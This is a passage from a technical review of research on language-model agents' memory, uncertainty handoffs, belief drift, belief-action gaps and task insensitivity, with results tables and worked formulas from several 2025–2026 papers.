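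An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same records of successful attempts. It took 9.5 steps on average, while an earlier method that completed 60.8% of the tasks took 13.0.

Most of this improvement may come from the training rather than the form of the memory. On ALFWorld's household tasks, a smaller model succeeded 48.5% of the time when it learned from complete successful attempts, including their wasted moves. Success rose to 84.5% when the training examples replaced those moves with useful ones, even though the model still used its full history. Adding PABU's memory raised success to 90.0% and halved the text the model had to read.

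*PABU* also makes clear that its belief state is not an estimate of probabilities. A progress record works well when the agent knows its goal. If the airline agent has misread the traveller's request, it will record "found a Friday morning flight" as progress even though she meant Thursday, and the record will not show that Thursday was possible.

*LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory that keeps several possibilities open, stored as numbers inside the model instead of text. One part, called Common, holds evidence that matters whichever possibility is true. Eight smaller parts, called Deltas, represent competing hypotheses, each with a weight. If an agent is looking for a laptop and finds none on the dresser, Common should retain that result while different Deltas place the laptop on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf.

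After each action, LAMB calculates how well each hypothesis predicted the outcome:

evidence for hypothesis i = ln P(outcome | hypothesis i) − average of this quantity over all hypotheses

Suppose the outcome had a probability of 0.05 under one hypothesis and 0.95 under another. The hypotheses' evidence scores are then −1.47 and 1.47. The difference, 2.94, is the log-likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule would use. LAMB feeds the scores into a trained network that revises the Deltas, and then calculates new weights from the result. Because it does not apply Bayes' rule directly, the weights need not match the correct posterior.

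| Environment | PABU | LAMB | Gemini 3 Flash, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, tasks completed | 86.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| ScienceWorld, tasks completed | 61.5% | 83.5% | 72.5% |
| BabyAI, progress | 89.6% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| Crafter, progress | 32.3% | 58.6% | 50.9% |

These figures come from Ding and colleagues, who built LAMB on Qwen3-8B. LAMB's largest gain in completed tasks is doubtful, because *PABU* reports a success rate of 85.5% on ScienceWorld for its own method, slightly above LAMB's. Gemini's result on ALFWorld also shows that a strong model with its full history does not need a special memory on some tasks.

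LAMB's clearest advantage was that it remembered failures. On ALFWorld, 20% of PABU's actions repeated a recently failed action, while none of LAMB's did. Ding and colleagues explain that a written memory typically records the agent's action but often not whether it failed or why. Copying may also have contributed, since Gumaan found that small models tend to repeat a failed call when its text is in their context. On ScienceWorld, however, a smaller share of PABU's actions were unnecessary (4.7%, against 9.5% for LAMB).

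The separate hypotheses account for only part of LAMB's success. Without them, the share of ALFWorld tasks completed within 50 steps fell from 95.5% to 90.5%. When the researchers kept the training but hid the memory from the part of the model that chooses actions, the agent still completed 82.0%.

Ding and colleagues also tested whether they could use each method's memory to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates. After eight further actions, they picked correctly 98% of the time with LAMB, 42% with a full text history and 25% with PABU, which is chance. The full history's low score must come from the test, which averaged the text into a single list of numbers, because the history itself still contains the observation word for word. The comparison is therefore biased towards LAMB.

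Applying LAMB to goals would be harder than applying it to the locations of laptops, because it learned from the simulator's record of where everything was during training. A developer would need similar labels for what users really wanted. People also can't easily inspect LAMB's hypotheses, and Ding and colleagues do not claim that each Delta has a definite meaning.

### When a conclusion loses its uncertainty

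A long task often passes from one component to another. One agent might interpret the traveller's request, a second search for flights and a third make the booking. If the first agent gives Friday a probability of 0.8 but passes on only the word "Friday", the later agents have no reason to check. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this failure confidence laundering (*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, 2026). They argue that uncertainty affects later decisions only if it is passed on between components. A single agent can also lose this uncertainty when it summarises its own earlier work.

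Passing on the number 0.8 would warn the next agent, but it would not reveal the alternative. A full written explanation would, at the cost of more text at every step. A second paper from the same group proposes a compromise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, pass on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compact set of numbers drawn from the model's internal activations. The activations are meant to preserve information about each candidate that its weight does not contain. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights. In one version,

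new weight ∝ old weight × exp(adjustment for the new evidence)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, except that the adjustment comes from the network rather than a known likelihood. Suppose the booking agent receives weights of 0.8 for Friday and 0.2 for Thursday. It then finds the traveller has a hotel reservation for Thursday night at her destination, and the network adjusts Thursday by 2 and Friday by 0. Thursday's weight rises to 0.65, which is a good reason to ask her before booking. If the agent had received only "Friday", it would have had no weight for Thursday to adjust.

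Shi and colleagues tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on four sets of questions. One agent formed candidate answers from private evidence, and a second received its handoff and then new evidence. LProp gave the best answers and best identified wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and question set. For Qwen3-8B on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, its AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.80. The next-best method scored 0.70, and UProp, which does not revise the answer, scored 0.56. LProp also used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average.

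Some of this lead may come from training on labelled examples for each setting, which UProp does not need. The researchers also varied the contents of the handoff, which is a better test of the idea. The second agent corrected fewer of the first agent's mistakes when it received only probabilities, or a written summary of up to 128 tokens, than when it received the full package. This supports the claim that the activations contain useful information.

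LProp has limits that matter for agents inferring goals. The list of candidates stays fixed after the first handoff. An "other" category can hold some of the probability, as it did in one of the four question sets, but it doesn't identify the missing answer. The method also needs access to a model's internal activations, which companies rarely provide, and one model may not be able to interpret a package made for another. All the tests used questions with known answers.

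### Beliefs that drift as text accumulates

An agent that keeps its full history avoids most of these losses, but anything in its context can then influence its beliefs, including text that is not evidence about the question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this influence by asking models for their position on an issue, giving them something to do, and then asking again.

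In two of the activities, a second model tried to change the first one's mind about moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns, either by debating it or by using a chosen technique to persuade it over ten rounds. In the other activities, the model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, or researched such topics on the web, without anyone arguing with it. The researchers then asked it 51 survey questions about issues such as gun control. The table shows how often the models' stated positions changed.

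| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

Changing position after a debate can be reasonable, because the other side may have made a good argument. The shifts after reading are smaller but more worrying in agents, since reading documents is an ordinary part of their work. Research had less effect, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole texts.

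Some of these changes may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same question by chance. But AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by one of the study's authors, reports that the shifts were statistically significant and followed the politics of the text. The summary mistakenly describes Grok 4 as "trained" on conservative philosophy, when Grok only had the text in its context.

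To find out what caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each survey question. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases, both when it saw everything and when 200 relevant sentences were missing. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information about the issue. The evidence is limited, since 200 sentences are a small part of a long book and the researchers' measure of relevance was crude. If the conclusion is right, it would be hard to prevent drift by filtering out passages on the topic.

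The same mechanism could affect an agent's beliefs about a user's goals, though the study did not test this. An agent planning a trip might read dozens of pages of advice on finding cheap flights and come to treat price as the traveller's main concern, although none of those pages is evidence about what she wants. Repeating her original request later in the context might help, but the study did not try it.

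Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool or action implied a position. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its stated positions more often than its behaviour (54.7% against 40.6%), while Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often (40.0% against 24.9%). In longer conversations, both models' stated positions mostly changed early, but their behaviour kept shifting. Asking an agent what it believes after a few turns could therefore miss later changes in its behaviour.

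## Whether actions follow from beliefs

An agent can hold an accurate belief and still not act on it. Small models often contradicted probabilities they had just stated, and a Gemma model that had correctly calculated which button to try next often pressed a different one. Even weaker models behave as if they had degrees of belief, but Smolin and Wilder suggest that a model may produce its action and its stated probability separately, instead of working out the probability first and then applying the decision rule in its instructions. The two can therefore disagree. Some apparent disagreement is only measurement error, as when a program misread the conclusions of models playing poker.

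### Two reasons for a bad choice

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, distinguish an agent that doesn't know enough from one that fails to use what it knows. Write b(s) for the probability the agent gives to state s of its environment, and U(a, s) for the value to the agent of taking action a in that state. If the agent takes action a, the belief-action gap is

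R = max over a′ of Σ b(s) × U(a′, s) − Σ b(s) × U(a, s)

This is how much worse the agent can expect to do than if it had taken the best action given its belief. The value of perfect information is

I = Σ b(s) × [max over a′ of U(a′, s)] − max over a′ of Σ b(s) × U(a′, s)

This is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning the true state before acting. The sum R + I is the expected regret, the average amount by which the action falls short of the best one for each state.

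Suppose the agent gives one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and each state has one suitable action:

| Choice | Value in state 1 (0.6) | Value in state 2 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action suited to state 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Action suited to state 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Learn the state, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

If the agent takes the action suited to state 2, its belief-action gap is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The value of perfect information is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the expected regret is the sum of the two, 0.6. If it takes the action suited to state 1, the gap is zero, but the value of perfect information is still 0.4.

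### A grid with a key and a door

Okcu and colleagues measured these quantities in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to cross a 9 by 9 grid, picking up a key to unlock a door on the way to a goal square. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but nothing from earlier steps. It reasoned in writing and then moved one cell.

The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its location, the key and the door. They inferred its values from its moves with inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that the model usually moves to whichever neighbouring state it values most. They inferred these values separately for moves the model made after reasoning and for moves they forced it to make immediately. The table gives averages for all 3,194 decisions and for the 762 decisions in states the probes were not trained on.

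| | All, before reasoning | All, after | New states, before | New states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted its measured beliefs better, but those beliefs were less precise. The probes' best guess of the model's location was within one cell of the truth 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. In new states, this loss of precision cancelled most of the benefit.

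The smaller gap after reasoning may partly reflect a better estimate of the model's values. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. If the estimated values are wrong, a move can look inconsistent with the model's beliefs when it follows from values the researchers missed. The values inferred before and after reasoning may also be on different scales, so 0.467 and 0.268 are hard to compare directly.

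More direct evidence comes from three decisions in which the model walked into a wall. When the researchers asked about the same grid, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. Yamin, Tang and colleagues found the reverse in diagnostic tasks, where models' decisions used information that their stated probabilities left out. But three cases are very few, and a separate question may have prompted the model to check something it had not considered when it moved.

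### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

A bad move can also be a sensible response to a false belief. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this with the same model on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. They trained a probe to predict what the model represented in each cell, and used its predictions to draw the model's map of the grid. These maps were about 70% accurate. They showed the agent and the goal in roughly the right places but often got the walls wrong.

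The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 58% would have been correct on the decoded map, so many failures could come from a poor picture of the grid rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these matches must be due to chance, because two of the four moves are often equally good. The model's moves also agreed slightly more often with the best routes on the real grid (87% on average) than with those on the decoded maps (82.5%), so the maps can't have captured all of the model's information about the grid.

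An agent may also fail because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use a capability. They infer the capability from the model's performance on smaller parts of the task. For example, a model that can measure accurately might take many measurements or settle for a rough estimate. A low score on the whole task does not distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that doesn't use it.

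### When the preferred action stops changing

Okcu and colleagues also tracked how the model's preference developed while it reasoned. They interrupted its reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced it to choose a move, and recorded the probability of each possible move. On average, the move it eventually made had a probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

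The model's preferred move typically stopped changing 49% of the way through its reasoning, after six changes on average. When the model stated its choice in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, typically by 523 tokens. A reader relying only on the written reasoning would therefore usually date the decision too late.

This definition relies on hindsight. Any series of changing preferences has a last change, so a commitment point does not show that the model had stopped considering alternatives. Even when the move the model eventually made had a probability above 0.9, the preference changed again in 9% of cases.

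To see whether changes of preference followed changes of belief, the researchers repeatedly asked the model six questions during 46 of these decisions: whether each of the four neighbouring cells was a wall, whether the model had the key and whether the door was open.

| Change in the preferred move | Number | Accompanied by a change in whether any answer was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Any change | 682 | 14 (2.1%) |
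| From a best move to a worse one | 161 | 6 (3.7%) |
| From a worse move to a best one | 182 | 3 (1.6%) |

The model answered 82.8% of the questions correctly before commitment and 83.0% afterwards. In 66 of the 161 changes for the worse, all six answers stayed correct.

The model's changes of move therefore did not usually come from correcting a mistake about its immediate surroundings. But it may have revised other beliefs. Choosing a move depends mainly on finding a route, and none of the six questions was about whether a corridor led to the key or the goal. The test also counted only changes between right and wrong answers, so it would miss a belief that became stronger or weaker without changing whether the answer was right. The reports did contain some useful information, because adding them to a predictor improved its predictions of when the model was about to abandon a good move.

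### Editing text and editing activations

Okcu and colleagues then tested whether changing the model's reasoning would change its choice. They gave it the grid from one decision with the start of its reasoning from another, in which it had made a different move. The model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move from the transplanted reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made on that grid. It favored the move from the transplanted reasoning even when they transplanted just the first tenth of that reasoning.

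Adding a single sentence could have a similar effect. When the sentence claimed that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched if its eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases.

Editing activations had much less effect. The researchers edited the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning, which predicted fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random pattern of the same size did. Replacing all 12 tokens' activations at one layer with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in at most 20.8% of cases. Arghal and colleagues also found that editing a single layer did not work and had to change every layer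 at once.

These results do not show that the text, rather than the activations, controls the model's decisions, because the model computes its activations from the text. A new sentence can affect every layer, while most of the edits changed only a small part of the computation. The activations that Okcu and colleagues edited were also known to reveal how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. Adding a sentence that names the correct answer shows that text can change the model's choice, not how the model normally chooses. Still, the results suggest that a false statement in an agent's written notes may redirect the agent even when the evidence against the statement is available to it.

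### When the goal is the hidden state

In all of these grid experiments, the prompt stated the goal and the model could see the goal square, so the experiments test beliefs about the state of the environment, not about the goal.

The formulas do carry over, with the goal g in place of the state s. Suppose again that the airline agent gives Friday a probability of 0.8 and Thursday 0.2, and that the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing. If the agent books Thursday, its belief-action gap is 8 − 2 = 6. If it books Friday, it acts entirely in line with its belief and the gap is zero, but it still takes a serious risk because it has a 0.2 chance of being wrong. The value of perfect information is still 2, the same as the value of asking her in the earlier calculation.

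The result changes if the agent counts asking as one of its actions. Suppose asking a question lowers the payoff by 0.5. Asking and then booking is worth 9.5, so booking Friday immediately now has a gap of 1.5. By this measure, an agent that knows it is unsure but doesn't ask is failing to act on its belief.

The method of inferring values is harder to transfer because agents with different beliefs can make the same booking. Researchers would have to decide how well each booking serves each possible goal and measure the agent's belief about the goal separately.

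Inferring a goal also usually requires evidence from earlier steps, which the model in Okcu and colleagues' grid never needed. Arghal and colleagues hid parts of a grid until the agent came near them. GPT-OSS-20B and the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking both revisited areas they had already explored and headed for dead ends they had already seen. They reasoned mostly about their current position and neglected past moves. Newer models' results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this weakness is now less severe.

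### Settled but not necessarily right

Commitment is harmful if it stops an agent from responding to evidence that it has the wrong goal. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) looks for an early sign of commitment by running an agent several times on the same question. If its internal activations at a given step are similar across runs, the agent may have settled on one way of proceeding.

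In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B attempted each of 100 HotpotQA questions ten times. When its activations at the fourth step were more similar across a question's ten runs, the number of steps it took varied less, with a correlation of −0.35. For Qwen 2.5 72B, the correlation was −0.65 at the layer where it was strongest.

Similar activations did not mean that the answer was right. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly with 21 that it usually got wrong but answered consistently. Average similarity was 0.903 for the first group and 0.932 for the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent that consistently picks the wrong day for a traveller's flight could therefore show activations as similar as those of an agent that picks the right day.

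Much of the original correlation can also be explained more simply, because runs that retrieve similar documents tend to have similar activations and behave similarly. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63, and the activations added almost nothing once the researchers accounted for text similarity. The relationship was also absent on hard questions.

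The researchers then told the agent, at its third step, to commit to a strategy. The number of steps it took varied 28% less than when they instead added a neutral passage of the same length. It varied only 15% less than the ordinary agent's, and that difference was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction and 92.3% for the ordinary agent.

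The experiments did not show an agent rejecting evidence that should have changed its mind, despite the paper's title. Mehta and Datta acknowledge this and reserve the term "premature commitment" for cases where settling early prevents a useful revision. Their measure could still help a developer decide which questions need more runs or a human check.

### Acting on the context instead of the task

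Objects unrelated to an agent's goal can also influence its actions. Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid with no door to open. GPT-OSS-20B still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested whether agents need a goal to act. They took 400 moments from household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see the history and its available actions, and the instructions allowed it to ask a question. The researchers separated moments when the context suggested a specific next step, such as buying a product once every option was selected, from moments when an important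 choice was still open. The table shows how often each model acted without asking about the task.

| Environment and situation | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, next step suggested | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| ALFWorld, choice still open | 29% | 14% | 58% |
| ScienceWorld, next step suggested | 60% | 58% | 96% |
| ScienceWorld, choice still open | 2% | 14% | 88% |
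| WebShop, next step suggested | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| WebShop, choice still open | 89% | 92% | 87% |

In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing. But it had already selected a grey curtain, so it assumed that grey was a requirement and bought the curtain.

This inference has some basis. The histories came from runs in which the agent had seen the real task, so the choice of grey was evidence about what the user wanted. A model that continues may be inferring the goal from part of a plan rather than ignoring the need for a goal. But that does not make it sensible to buy something without asking. In 96% of the shopping responses in which DeepSeek acted, it also acknowledged that the task was unclear. According to a second model that judged the responses, every one of those actions depended on missing details of the goal.

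Liu and colleagues also tested agents on complete tasks with shortened or contradictory descriptions. When agents could ask for clarification, they asked no questions in 82% of runs. The effect on success depended on what was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell only from 95% to 90% on household tasks, where a shortened request such as "kettle shelf" still made the goal fairly clear. It fell from 84% to 52% on science tasks, where the descriptions left out details such as which box to use for which result. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 62 science tasks with the incomplete description that it had completed with the full one, and it asked no questions in 59 of them.

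### How training can weaken the influence of the task

Training may contribute to agents acting in ways that don't follow from their beliefs. Developers often fine-tune agents on records of successful runs. A model can learn to predict the recorded action either by checking what the task requires or by continuing a familiar sequence, and ordinary training rewards both equally.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on such records. During training, the models generally paid less attention to the task description and more to the current observation. Attention is imperfect evidence of whether a model uses the task, because later tokens can also carry information about it. The researchers therefore also substituted a task that made the recorded action wrong, and counted how often the models took that action anyway. For instance, if the recorded action was to select blue on a product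 page and the new task asked for red, selecting blue would count.

| Model and training updates | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 20 | 3.5% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 800 | 14.3% | 6.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20 | 11.1% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 800 | 42.9% | 16.3% | 19.5% |
| Ministral 8B, 20 | 14.0% | 8.6% | 1.9% |
| Ministral 8B, 800 | 55.0% | 33.1% | 22.9% |

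The rate rose between these two points in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Training the model on examples that restated the task before each action did not prevent the increase. In one test, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but it then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Their remedy, TPNLL, penalises a model if changing the task has less effect on its predictions than it did before training. Let L be the model's average prediction error (its negative log-likelihood per token) on a recorded response with the original task, and L′ its error on the same response with a similar but different task. A larger ratio L′/L means that the response depends more on the task. The penalty for each example is

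max(0, ln(L′/L before training) − ln(L′/L now))

Suppose the errors are 1.0 and 1.5 before training, giving a ratio of 1.5. Training reduces them to 0.4 and 0.5. The model now predicts the response better under both tasks, but the ratio has fallen to 1.25. The penalty is ln(1.5/1.25), or 0.18. The method multiplies this penalty by 0.3 and adds the result to the ordinary training loss.

On task types absent from training, TPNLL raised average success from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The replacement tasks had to resemble the originals; random ones produced little or no improvement, possibly because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model had little to learn from the contrast.

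Liu and colleagues also tested a reinforcement-learning version of their remedy on Qwen3-4B. The model succeeded on 59.4% of new household tasks after training with the remedy, compared with 46.7% after ordinary training. On shopping tasks, the model took the recorded but now wrong action 10.0% of the time before training, 34.8% after ordinary training and 28.4% after training with the remedy.
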